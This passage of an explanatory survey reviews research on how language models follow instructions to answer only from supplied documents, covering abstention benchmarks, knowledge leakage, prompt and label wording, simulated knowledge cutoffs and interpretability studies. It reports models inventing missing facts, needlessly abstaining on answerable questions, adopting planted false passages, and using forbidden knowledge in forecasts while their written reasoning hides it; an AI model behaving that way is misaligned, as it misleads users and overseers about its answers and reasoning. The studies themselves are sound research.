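However, the 147 runs covered only 37 different questions. Even if those questions are a fair sample of what users might ask, no failures on 37 questions is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The scoring could also miss leaked knowledge, because it first looks for phrases such as "not provided" or "unclear" and counts any response containing one as an abstention. For example, a response saying that the passages don't name the team, but that it was the San Francisco 49ers, could pass as an abstention. Fasolino found similarly mixed responses in another part of the study, where he altered the passages to make them false. Of the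 responses that repeated a false detail, 57.6% also declined to commit to an answer.

Strict obedience reduced the model's accuracy. With passages that the search system had retrieved normally, the model answered 77.6% of questions correctly, about six percentage points fewer than with no passages. Because the search had missed the relevant evidence, the model failed to answer eight questions that it could answer from memory. For example, when asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for, it correctly named the 49ers without documents but replied "Not enough information" with them. When all the passages were irrelevant, its accuracy fell from 83.7% to zero.

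The six-point figure is approximate because the model needed a different instruction when it had no documents. It also comes from questions about famous people and places, which a model is likely to answer correctly from its training. A model could answer few questions about a company's notice period or refund policy that way, so restricting it to the documents would lose few correct answers, and a developer would probably accept the loss. For general knowledge, a model that answers strictly from the documents can be less useful with a search system than without one.

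A model that follows the instruction to use only the supplied documents also cannot use its own knowledge to correct a false one. When Fasolino successfully altered all three passages, the model failed on 72.0% of the questions it had answered correctly from the originals, often by abstaining.

### Why the two results differ

The choice of model doesn't seem to explain why Fasolino's model abstained every time. Muhamed and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, and the 70B version had 3.1 times its refusal accuracy on the single-passage test, so the 8B version can't have scored above about 32%. Compression could have changed the behaviour of Fasolino's model, but there is no obvious reason why it would make a model so much better at abstaining.

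The passages are a more likely explanation. The model only had to notice that Fasolino's irrelevant passages were about a different subject from the question. The test on the Aalto course page, which paired a question about the capital of Finland with a creation myth, was similarly easy. In RefusalBench, the passages are about the right subject and may contain everything except one detail. The model has to read closely to notice the gap, and with ten passages it has to check them all. That would also explain the 54.3% failure rate that Wang and colleagues found with pages that closely matched the question.

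Some evidence counts against this explanation. In Fasolino's ordinary retrieval test, the passages were often close to the subject, yet the model still abstained in 12.2% of runs, including on questions such as the one about Kaepernick. He did not count how often it filled a gap from memory when the passages fell short, so the abstentions may be only the cases where it obeyed the instruction.

The required form of refusal may also matter. Fasolino's model had one short phrase to use whenever the context was insufficient. RefusalBench made models choose among seven codes with an order of precedence, and marked a refusal wrong if it used the wrong code. This would lower refusal accuracy even if the models recognised every flaw. The scoring cannot explain why they answered 56.9% of the questions with missing information in the ten-passage test, because those responses were not refusals.

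Developers will probably see results closer to RefusalBench than to Fasolino's 147 abstentions, because search systems rank passages by their similarity to the question. But the nine models in the table are now old, and newer ones may be better at noticing when a document lacks the answer.

### Models that reason before answering

Most leading models now write out some reasoning before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this made two open reasoning models worse at noticing when information is missing, although it ought to help. The benchmark combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight.

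AbstentionBench does not test grounding instructions, and many of its questions come with no document to restrict the model to. The sets closest to RAG, such as SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, pair questions with a passage or a scientific paper that may not contain the answer. The researchers made three sets by taking ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question, including the information needed to solve them.

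One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B abstained 24% less on average than Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, respectively. The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects their reasoning training emphasised. They sometimes invented the missing numbers and used them to solve the problem.

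Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions. It did not abstain more often on unanswerable questions, and on some question sets it abstained less often. Its reasoning often included doubts that were missing from its final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers during training teaches models to commit to an answer.

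Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In the single-passage RefusalBench test, allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning changed its refusal accuracy by only about one percentage point in either direction. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in AbstentionBench when the researchers changed its reasoning effort. The decline may therefore come from how particular models learned to reason. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

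Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, describing when a model should not answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often with this prompt, without much increase in needless abstention. The researchers doubt that it gives models any real ability to reason about uncertainty, but this may not matter to a developer as long as the model abstains when it should. Since the same models did better with clearer instructions, part of the problem was what they had been told.

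The grader, another language model, agreed with humans 88% of the time on whether a model had abstained. That is accurate enough to detect a large change, but grading errors could explain differences of a few percentage points between models.

### Questions the model can already answer

Most of these tests use facts from Wikipedia or other public sources, which models have usually seen in training. This makes the results hard to interpret. A correct response doesn't show that the model used the documents, even when they contain the answer. When they don't, the number of unsupported answers depends partly on how much the model has memorized. A test that scores only accuracy will also give a model credit for correct answers from memory, even though it was told to use only the documents.

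Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, asked models questions from three popular test sets without supplying any documents. GPT-5 correctly answered 50.0% of HotpotQA questions, 62.9% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 75.0% of QASC questions. Across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy ranged from 31.1% to 82.0%. They call this knowledge leakage, a term that describes a question, unlike parametric leakage, which describes an answer. They also warn that a test set gets worse with age because its questions end up in the training data of later models.

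Their solution, SeedRG, rewrites an existing question so that memory no longer helps. It works in four steps:

1. A language model maps the facts that someone must connect to reach the answer.
2. It replaces the people, places and other names with unfamiliar ones of the same type, such as one composer with another, in the question, the answer and the documents.
3. The software checks that the new question requires the same chain of reasoning.
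4. It asks a model the new question three times without documents, and discards the question if any response is correct.

Without the documents, the three models answered only 1.4 to 17.0% of the rewritten questions correctly. Simply asking a language model to write new questions that depend on their documents worked much less well, because the tested models could still answer 18 to 53% of those questions from memory.

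Memory also seems to have improved scores even when models had the right documents. With those documents, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the original HotpotQA questions to 43.2% on the rewritten ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 93.2% to 73.0%. Liu and colleagues designed the rewriting to keep the difficulty the same, so the models may have lost accuracy partly because they could no longer rely on memory. The rewritten documents may also be harder to follow, because replacing a real name can make a passage contradict itself or contradict what a model knows, as it did in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues.

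For *RepLiQA* (2024), Monteiro, Noël and colleagues had people write documents about imaginary events and then write questions about them, including some that the documents do not answer. Because the events were invented, no model could have learned about them from earlier texts. The researchers released the documents in batches, so that later batches would still be new to models after the first became public.

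Invented documents work well for testing whether a model reads what it receives and detects when something is missing. They are less useful for measuring parametric leakage, because the model has no memory of the imaginary events, so any answer it gives to an unanswerable question about them is made up. A model might pass this test and still add 1889 to a passage about the Eiffel Tower, where it can supply the correct date from memory. Measuring leakage requires questions that the model can answer without documents, paired with passages that leave the answer out. Fasolino's study comes closest to this, but it used only 37 questions, and its passages were easy to dismiss.

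Models can still draw on general knowledge when the names in a document are invented. If an imaginary company's service agreement leaves out the notice period, for example, the model can supply a typical one.

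## Experiments that change only the wording of the prompt

The experiments so far mostly changed the documents. Researchers test how much depends on the instruction itself by keeping the question and passages the same and changing only the words around them.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) compared two main prompts that differ only by a one-sentence rule added to one of them. The test, GRAB-RAG, used three small open models and 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, where most answers require combining two facts.

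| Part of the prompt | Baseline | Explicit abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding instruction | "Answer the question using ONLY the provided context" | The same |
| Context and question | Five passages, then the question | The same |
| Rule for missing answers | None | "If the context does not contain enough information to answer the question", the model must abstain |
| Reply format | A decision ("answer" or "abstain"), then the answer, a confidence score and brief reasoning | The same |

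Setiawan tried both prompts with two kinds of bad context. The first consisted of five passages that the search system had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. The second consisted of four passages that lacked the answer and one in which the software had replaced the correct answer with a false one. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it replaced Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. GRAB-RAG treats declining to answer as the only correct response to either kind. The table gives the percentage of questions that the models answered anyway.

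| Model and questions | Answer missing, baseline | Answer missing, with rule | False passage, baseline | False passage, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 26.7 | 1.0 | 81.7 | 43.1 |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 3.0 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 3.0 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 3.6 | 0.9 | 47.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 71.3 |
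| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.6 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 19.4 |

When the answer was missing, the rule cut Phi-4-mini's answer rate on Natural Questions from 26.7% to 1.0%, or from 54 questions to 2. The other answer rates could not fall much, because the models already abstained at least 96% of the time under the baseline prompt.

That is surprising after the failures in RefusalBench, especially since these passages came from near the top of the search results. The reply format may explain it, because even the baseline prompt offers "abstain" as a choice, and the model has to decide whether to abstain before it writes any of the answer. The passages may also have been easier to reject than those in RefusalBench, which often lacked only one detail.

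### Enough evidence or correct evidence

The same rule worked much less well against a false passage. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 74.3% of the Natural Questions items, and the average across models and question sets fell only from 58.2% to 41.6%. Setiawan concludes that the rule makes a model check whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether it is correct. For example, a false passage that names Anne Archer as the singer still contains enough information to answer the question.

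This reading fits Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, which does not require the answer to be true. It also means that in many of these failures the models were following the prompt. Under the explicit-abstention prompt, 63% of the answers repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% gave the true answer, so the models were mostly relying on the document. They also had little knowledge to help them catch the error, since they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without any passages.

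When the passages were good, the rule lowered the share of questions that the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and 378 answers became abstentions. By a strict comparison with the reference answers, 205 of those answers had been wrong and 173 correct. Phi-4-mini, which benefited most from the rule, accounts for about three-quarters of the drop. Its answer rate on Natural Questions fell from 89.0% to 56.2%, while Llama's fell from 94.4% to 89.4%.

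A longer prompt told the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient before deciding whether to answer. When the passage was false, this prompt lowered the average answer rate only a little further, from 41.6% to 37.8%. It also made the models abstain more often on questions they could answer.

Setiawan also tried two checks that use the model's memory to test the passages. In both, the model answers the question again without the passages. Under the first check, the system abstains if this answer from memory differs from the answer based on the passages. Under the second, it abstains if a separate model, trained to recognise contradictions, finds that any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both checks keep the original response when the model has no confident answer from memory.

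These checks reduced the answer rate with a false passage to 13.3% and 14.0%. But with good passages, the models answered only 33.4% and 54.7% of the questions, because the answers they remembered were so often wrong. When Setiawan gave the contradiction check the correct answer instead of the remembered one, in a trial with Llama on Natural Questions, the share of answerable questions it needlessly rejected fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. A real system doesn't have the correct answer to compare, and Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not remedies. The checks would probably do even worse on a company's private documents, which a model has never seen.

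### Offering the model a way not to answer

Both GRAB-RAG prompts let the model abstain, so comparing them can't show how much offering that option matters. Ling, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2026), using three smaller commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano. They gave the models a set of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. Every question had a definite answer. They then added "Unknown" as a third option.

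Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on a set of formal logic puzzles. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. In one response, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

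Ling and colleagues then removed the third option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models answered about 66% correctly. The researchers conclude that the models had abstained on questions they could answer. This is only partly convincing, because guessing between true and false would give 50%. A model that could solve a third of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about two-thirds, so many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. The models also answered "Unknown" much more often when the facts left the conclusion open.

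The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice exams, where accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points. But the true-or-false questions are closer to RAG, because the model has to judge a claim from supplied facts. A developer who gives the model a set reply to use when the answer is missing can therefore expect it to sometimes abstain needlessly, especially when the answer requires several steps of reasoning.

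A strict prompt can also lower accuracy without causing many abstentions. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models 959 questions with passages that supported the correct answer. Adding an instruction to stay faithful to the context lowered the share of correct answers from 98.68% to 91.26%. Abstentions rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%, so most of the lost correct answers became wrong or otherwise unusable responses. The instruction changed the rules on context, outside knowledge and abstention at once, so the researchers could not tell which change caused the loss.

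### The label in front of a document

Developers usually put a heading or tag in front of the documents in a prompt, often without testing the choice. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, found that this label can determine whether a model accepts what follows. They took 500 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, most of which have ten options, and chose one wrong option for each. They put a statement before each question, such as "The answer is (B)" followed by the text of that option, and changed only the label in front of the statement.

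GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 80.2% of the time when the label was "Reference:" and 11.4% of the time when it was "Example:". On 345 of the 500 questions, it gave the false answer under "Reference:" but not under "Example:", and the reverse happened on only one question. The table shows the labels that the researchers tested on all four models.

| Model | Correct without the false statement (%) | False answer, no label (%) | False answer, "Instruction:" (%) | False answer, "Example:" (%) |
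|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 72.4 | 95.6 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4 | 44.6 | 74.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 32.0 |

The low rates under "Example:" are arguably sensible, because "Example: The answer is (B)" could be there to show the form of a reply rather than to answer the question. For Llama-3-8B, the made-up label "Zorple:" produced even more false answers (88.4%) than "Instruction:", so at least in that model, the effect seems to come more from "Example:" weakening the statement than from other labels giving it authority.

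A stronger instruction at the end of the prompt reduced the label's effect but did not remove it. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to answer based on the reference above, it gave the false answer 99.6% of the time with the label "Reference:" and 26.8% of the time with "Example:".

They also measured the effect inside Qwen2.5-7B's output probabilities, just before it wrote an answer. For each question, they subtracted the logarithm of the correct option's probability from that of the false option:

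gap = log p(false option) − log p(correct option)

A positive gap means the model favours the false option. The average gap was 9.149 under "Reference:", 9.196 under "Instruction:" and −5.697 under "Example:". If these are natural logarithms, the false option was typically about 9,400 times as probable as the correct one under "Reference:" but about 1/300 as probable under "Example:", so changing the label reversed a strong preference.

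The label's effect was much smaller when the false statement looked more like a document. When Zhu and colleagues wrote that "a background passage states" the false answer, GPT-5.5 adopted it 39.4% of the time under "Reference:" and 23.2% under "Example:". The label mattered little for arithmetic. Given a school mathematics problem with a false earlier solution, GPT-5.5 worked out its own answer and never adopted the false one. The main result still held when the model had to answer in a short phrase instead of copying an option letter. It then adopted the false answer 76.0% of the time under "Reference:" and 5.2% under "Example:".

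The experiment used no search system, and its main prompt did not restrict the model to the supplied text, so it doesn't show that renaming a heading would change a RAG system's answers by 69 points. The 16-point gap with the passage-like statement is a better guide, and it is still large enough that developers should test their labels.

### The wording of an earlier answer

In a conversation, the prompt also contains what the user and the model have already written. *Three Regimes* found that models followed a document less often after giving their own answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, showed that the phrasing of that earlier answer also matters. They asked four open models research questions without documents and recorded their wrong answers. They then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation, with search tools switched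 off and the same passages in every version.

In one version, the wrong answer appeared as a confident earlier statement by the assistant ("The answer is …"). In another, the user said they were certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows how much each wording changed the abstention rate, in percentage points, when the passages were on topic but did not contain the correct answer.

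| Model | Confident assistant | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The confident statement made Gemma abstain much less often, while the insistent user made gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 abstain more. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording. The change of speaker may not explain the opposite effects, because the user's message also asked for confirmation. A model may reply that it can't confirm a claim, and the scoring counts that reply as abstention. Pagadala and colleagues changed the speaker and the request together, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

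Some of Gemma's refusals turned into confident wrong answers. It abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. When the conversation included a confident wrong answer, Gemma still abstained on 190 of these questions, but it repeated the wrong answer on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31. The other two responses failed. The wrong answers in the conversation had originally come from Gemma's memory, so the conversation brought back mistakes that Gemma would otherwise have left out of its responses.

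The wording could also make a model fail to give an answer that the passages contained. On questions with such passages, Nemotron lost 102 correct answers and gained 18 with the confident statement, a net loss of 16.1 percentage points. With the insistent user, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and gpt-oss's by 12.6. Under this pressure, gpt-oss abstained more often than it agreed with the user.

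These prompts told the models to answer from the information in the conversation, which included the earlier answer, so repeating that answer was a poor use of the evidence but did not break the instruction. A strict rule to use only the passages might have reduced the effect, but the researchers did not test one.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest way to test whether a model obeys an instruction not to use its memory is to supply no facts. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), researchers asked six models questions meant for a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, but wrote "No facts are available." in place of the facts.

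With a strict instruction to use only the supplied facts, the models' average score was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. With a permissive instruction, it was 0.299. The models could therefore produce some of the answers but almost always left them out when told to. A second strict wording worked slightly better, with a score of 0.019, so the result did not depend on one particular phrase. But the prompt made it explicit that there were no facts, which is the easiest case, and the researchers point out that a working RAG system would not normally create it.

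Other researchers have tested whether a model can ignore only part of its knowledge. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), they told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B to act as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. The researchers compared three kinds of question:

- **Facts that changed.** With a cutoff in 2022, the model should name Joe Biden as the US president. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time.
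- **Words that changed meaning.** With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The instruction worked about 70.0% of the time.
- **Consequences of later events.** With a cutoff in 2018, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it could not know that the pandemic would delay them until 2021. The instruction worked about 19.2% of the time.

The models could usually withhold a fact when the question asked for it directly. They did much worse when the forbidden fact only affected the answer, as the pandemic does in the Olympics question. That question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to work out which facts to ignore.

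In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) got better results by having the model restate its cutoff in one short sentence before answering. On the questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 64.6%. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered it to 25.1%. The researchers suggest that free reasoning leads the model to recall the events it should ignore. A short restatement puts the rule immediately before the answer.

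The success rates are less reliable than these comparisons. Both studies used the looser measure, which counts any change of answer as a success. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o succeeded by this measure on 14.4% of the questions about consequences in the first study and 56.7% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff, which may explain some of the difference.

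They also tested direct recall, using 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They set the cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether it had ever occurred. The model correctly answered no 72.0% of the time. That rose to 89.5% when it first restated the cutoff and then gave a relevant fact known by that date. Step-by-step reasoning also helped here, raising the rate to 82.2%. Such reasoning seems to do harm mainly when the model has to imagine how events would have unfolded.

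### Knowledge that affects a forecast without appearing in it

A model can also obey a cutoff date in everything it writes and still use what it knows about later events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with forecasting questions from the website Metaculus. Nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimated the probability of events between 2023 and 2025. The models' training data included some of the outcomes but ended before others. The prompt told the models to use only what they could have known before January 1, 2023.

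The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast the older events no better than the newer ones.

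The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older events. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

Human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the older questions were not simply easier. The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204, although the two models did about equally well on events that neither model's training data covered.

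The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the problem. When the prompt asked for reasoning, 98.8% of the written reasoning from models trained to reason contained no reference to events after the cutoff. Yet those models kept a larger advantage on the older events than the other models did. In a rare visible case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited approval by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

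This result conflicts with *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, where models trained to reason did much better on the questions about consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them, compared with about 15% for DeepSeek-V3. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A model can use the usual four-year cycle to infer that the Olympics would be in 2020. There is no such rule for estimating the chance of a ceasefire, so what the model remembers can influence its estimate without any visible sign.

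Forecasting is harder than answering from documents because the model has no other text to rely on and must give a number, so it can't abstain. Telling a model not to use its memory works best when the forbidden fact is itself the answer to the question and the prompt gives the model something else to write, such as a false name in the document or a set reply for missing answers. The instruction is least reliable when the task requires judgement. Summarising the risks in a contract, for example, requires more judgement than finding its renewal date.

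### Asking for brief or careful answers

Developers often add general requests about style, which can also affect accuracy. *Phare* (2025) compared neutral system prompts with ones that asked for short answers. Requests for brevity significantly affected 11 of 17 models on factual questions and questions involving misinformation, and lowered performance by up to 20%. This may be because correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it.

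*Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) reports a much smaller effect from brevity. Adding "Please write as concisely as possible" lowered correctness by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The two results are compatible if brevity mainly lowers correctness when the question contains something false. Neither shows what happens under a grounding instruction. A short answer then leaves less room to explain that something is missing, but also less room to add facts from memory.

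In a smaller experiment, Pagadala and colleagues added a paragraph telling models to think carefully, aim for accuracy and avoid careless mistakes, but it had little effect. Nemotron gave 31 correct responses out of 72 with or without the paragraph, and Qwen3.5's total rose from 33 to 34. Half of the responses used passages that did not contain the answer, so neither model could have scored much above 36.

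A more specific instruction told the models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis, check it against the evidence and abstain if the evidence was insufficient. With this instruction, Nemotron's abstentions rose from 2 to 13 and its wrong answers fell from 39 to 25, with almost no loss of correct answers. But when the passages were in a separate system message, the same instruction cut Nemotron's correct answers from 24 to 13, partly because the number of responses with formatting the software could not read rose from 1 to 12.

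### Flips on the same question

In the experiment with passages that contained the answer, the confident earlier statement didn't change Qwen3.5's overall accuracy, but ten correct answers became wrong and ten wrong ones became correct. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because the researchers sampled only one response to each prompt, with some randomness. When they reran Qwen3.5 as a search agent with the same prompt, its accuracy fell from 29% to 25%.

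Chance can't explain the 345 changes against one in the label experiment, or most of the needless abstentions that Ling and colleagues found. When they repeated the questions three times, the models chose "Unknown" every time on 66.1% of them. Setiawan always took the most likely token, so random sampling didn't cause the 378 lost answers in GRAB-RAG. Some of those may still have been close decisions, where a small change in probability was enough to alter the first word.

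Rewording the question usually changes average accuracy only slightly. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered the share of correct answers by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 0.8 for GPT-4o. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the researchers also counted a question as reliably answered only if the model was correct on every paraphrase.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) applied a similar standard to instructions about the number of words in a response. GPT-5 succeeded on 96.0% of the original prompts, and on 88.0% when it had to succeed on all ten slightly different versions. Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. If GPT-5's failures had been independent, its score would have dropped to about 66% (0.96 to the tenth power). Its failures were therefore concentrated in a few prompts, and it followed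 most of the others however they were worded.

Scoring errors cause some apparent flips. Pagadala and colleagues tested a small model with and without a wrong suggestion in the conversation, collecting 400 responses in each condition. Without the suggestion, 154 responses were scored as correct; with it, none were. Every response scored as wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had requested and the scoring software did not remove. The suggestion had only changed how often the model added the marker. After the researchers deleted the markers, all 800 responses were scored as correct.

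Larger or newer models are often more consistent at following rules about when to abstain. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), researchers asked 100 questions without any supporting text. No model abstained until they added an instruction to do so. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then abstained on all 100, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. Ling and colleagues also found fewer needless abstentions in the larger chat versions of Gemma.

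A more capable model can be more sensitive to wording. Replacing "Instruction:" with "Example:" changed GPT-5.5's rate of false answers by 84.2 percentage points and Llama-3-8B's by 53.4. GPT-5.5 may be better at distinguishing an instruction from an example. If so, a developer's choice of words could matter more as models get better at following instructions.

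## Studies of the model's internals and training

If a model gives the year 1889 when the passage leaves it out, the model may have failed to detect that the year was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. Researchers can investigate this in open models, whose weights anyone can download, by recording or changing the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

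Recording these numbers can show that a part of the model behaves differently when an answer is wrong, but not that the part affects the answer. To show that, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching the part off and running the same prompt again. Most models they have studied this way are small, with 2 to 14 billion weights, so the findings may not hold for the leading commercial models.

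### How memory and documents meet

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The list starts out representing just that token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers.

Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add information to a token's stream. Each layer of the model has many attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and brings information from the heavily weighted ones into the current token's stream. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time, transforming the numbers already in the stream and adding the result. Researchers regard feed-forward layers as the main store of facts from training.

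After the last layer, the model uses the sum to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

Suppose again that an answer about the Eiffel Tower so far reads "Builders finished it in". Attention heads can add information from the passage, the question and the grounding instruction. Feed-forward layers can add information that favours "1889", because the residual stream now represents the tower. These contributions are all summed, so the instruction works only if it weakens the ones from memory or adds enough in favour of another token.

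### Copying and recalling

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for this competition in Llama-2-7B. They used RAGTruth, a collection of document-based model responses in which people had marked the statements that the documents contradicted or did not support.

They devised one score for attention heads and another for feed-forward layers. The score for an attention head measures how close in meaning the token the model is writing is to the 10% of the document's tokens that the head gives the most weight. The score for a feed-forward layer measures how much the layer changes the probabilities of the next token.

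In responses with unsupported statements, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had lower scores on average than in sound responses, which suggests that the model was using the document less. The later feed-forward layers had higher scores. The heads most closely linked to errors tended to be copying heads, which have weights suited to reproducing earlier tokens. These heads usually attended to the right part of the document, but the model lost the information before writing the answer.

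The researchers then disturbed the copying heads and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward layers. Both changes affected the probability of sound responses more than the same changes to other components did. This shows that these components matter to a sound response, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the original errors, because damaging a useful component can spoil a response in many ways.

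The score for feed-forward layers is also an imperfect measure of memory, because it counts any change to the probabilities, whether or not a stored fact caused it. When Llama's stored knowledge included the right answer, these layers changed the probabilities less than in the faulty responses. A high score may therefore indicate fabrication more than correct recall of a fact such as 1889.

### Heads that change roles

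Some earlier researchers had sorted attention heads into "memory heads" and "context heads". Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can depend on the passage. They gave Gemma-2b, a small Google model, a false capital for a country, in either one sentence or a fluent paragraph, and asked it for that country's capital. They then switched off components and measured how the probabilities of the true and false capitals changed.

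The researchers picked the four heads that, when switched off, most increased the probability of the false capital in the one-sentence version. With the fluent paragraph, switching off two of these heads lowered that probability instead. Switching off one of the two raised the probability by 13 percentage points with the sentence but lowered it by 17 points with the paragraph.

Combining interventions didn't work reliably either. With the fluent paragraph, Gemma gave the true capital a probability of only 0.03. Switching off the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because each head works on a stream that earlier layers have already changed, so changing one head alters what the later ones do.

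Small changes to a prompt can have large and inconsistent effects. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of text about plant cells between a false statement and the question. In one Pythia model, this raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%, but the same kind of text lowered it by up to 39 points in some Ministral models and up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers that came from the model's memory by 95 points.

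They also converted the residual stream into probabilities after every layer, to see when one answer became more likely than the other. In all the model families they tested, the probabilities of the remembered answer and the document's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This method detects an answer only once it is nearly in its final form, so the model may select one in an earlier layer.

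### A direction that selects the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found that a model can select which source to use before either answer appears. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", asked for the capital of France, and told the model either to ignore the context or to use only the context. The model passed an item only if it answered Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. The researchers had first trained it on this task until it passed about 90% of new items.

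Next, they ran the same question under both instructions and copied the attention heads' output from one run into the other. Copying it in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer entered the residual stream later, and layer 24 was important for both the remembered answer and the one from the context.

The researchers then searched the stream after layer 16 for a single direction that carried the choice. A direction here is a fixed pattern across the numbers in the stream, and the stream can contain more or less of it. They replaced the amount of this pattern with a value of their own:

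new h = h − (u · h)u + cu

Here h is the stream at the last token of the prompt, u is the direction, and u · h is how much of u is already in h. The formula replaces that amount with a chosen amount, c. The researchers set c to 6 to make the model use the context and to −6 to make it use its memory.

The trained model passed 83% of the items with only this value set and no written instruction, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. Setting the same direction in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had not had the special training, led it to pass 73%, far more than it did with written instructions. So the ordinary version already had a way of switching between sources, but written instructions only partly triggered it.

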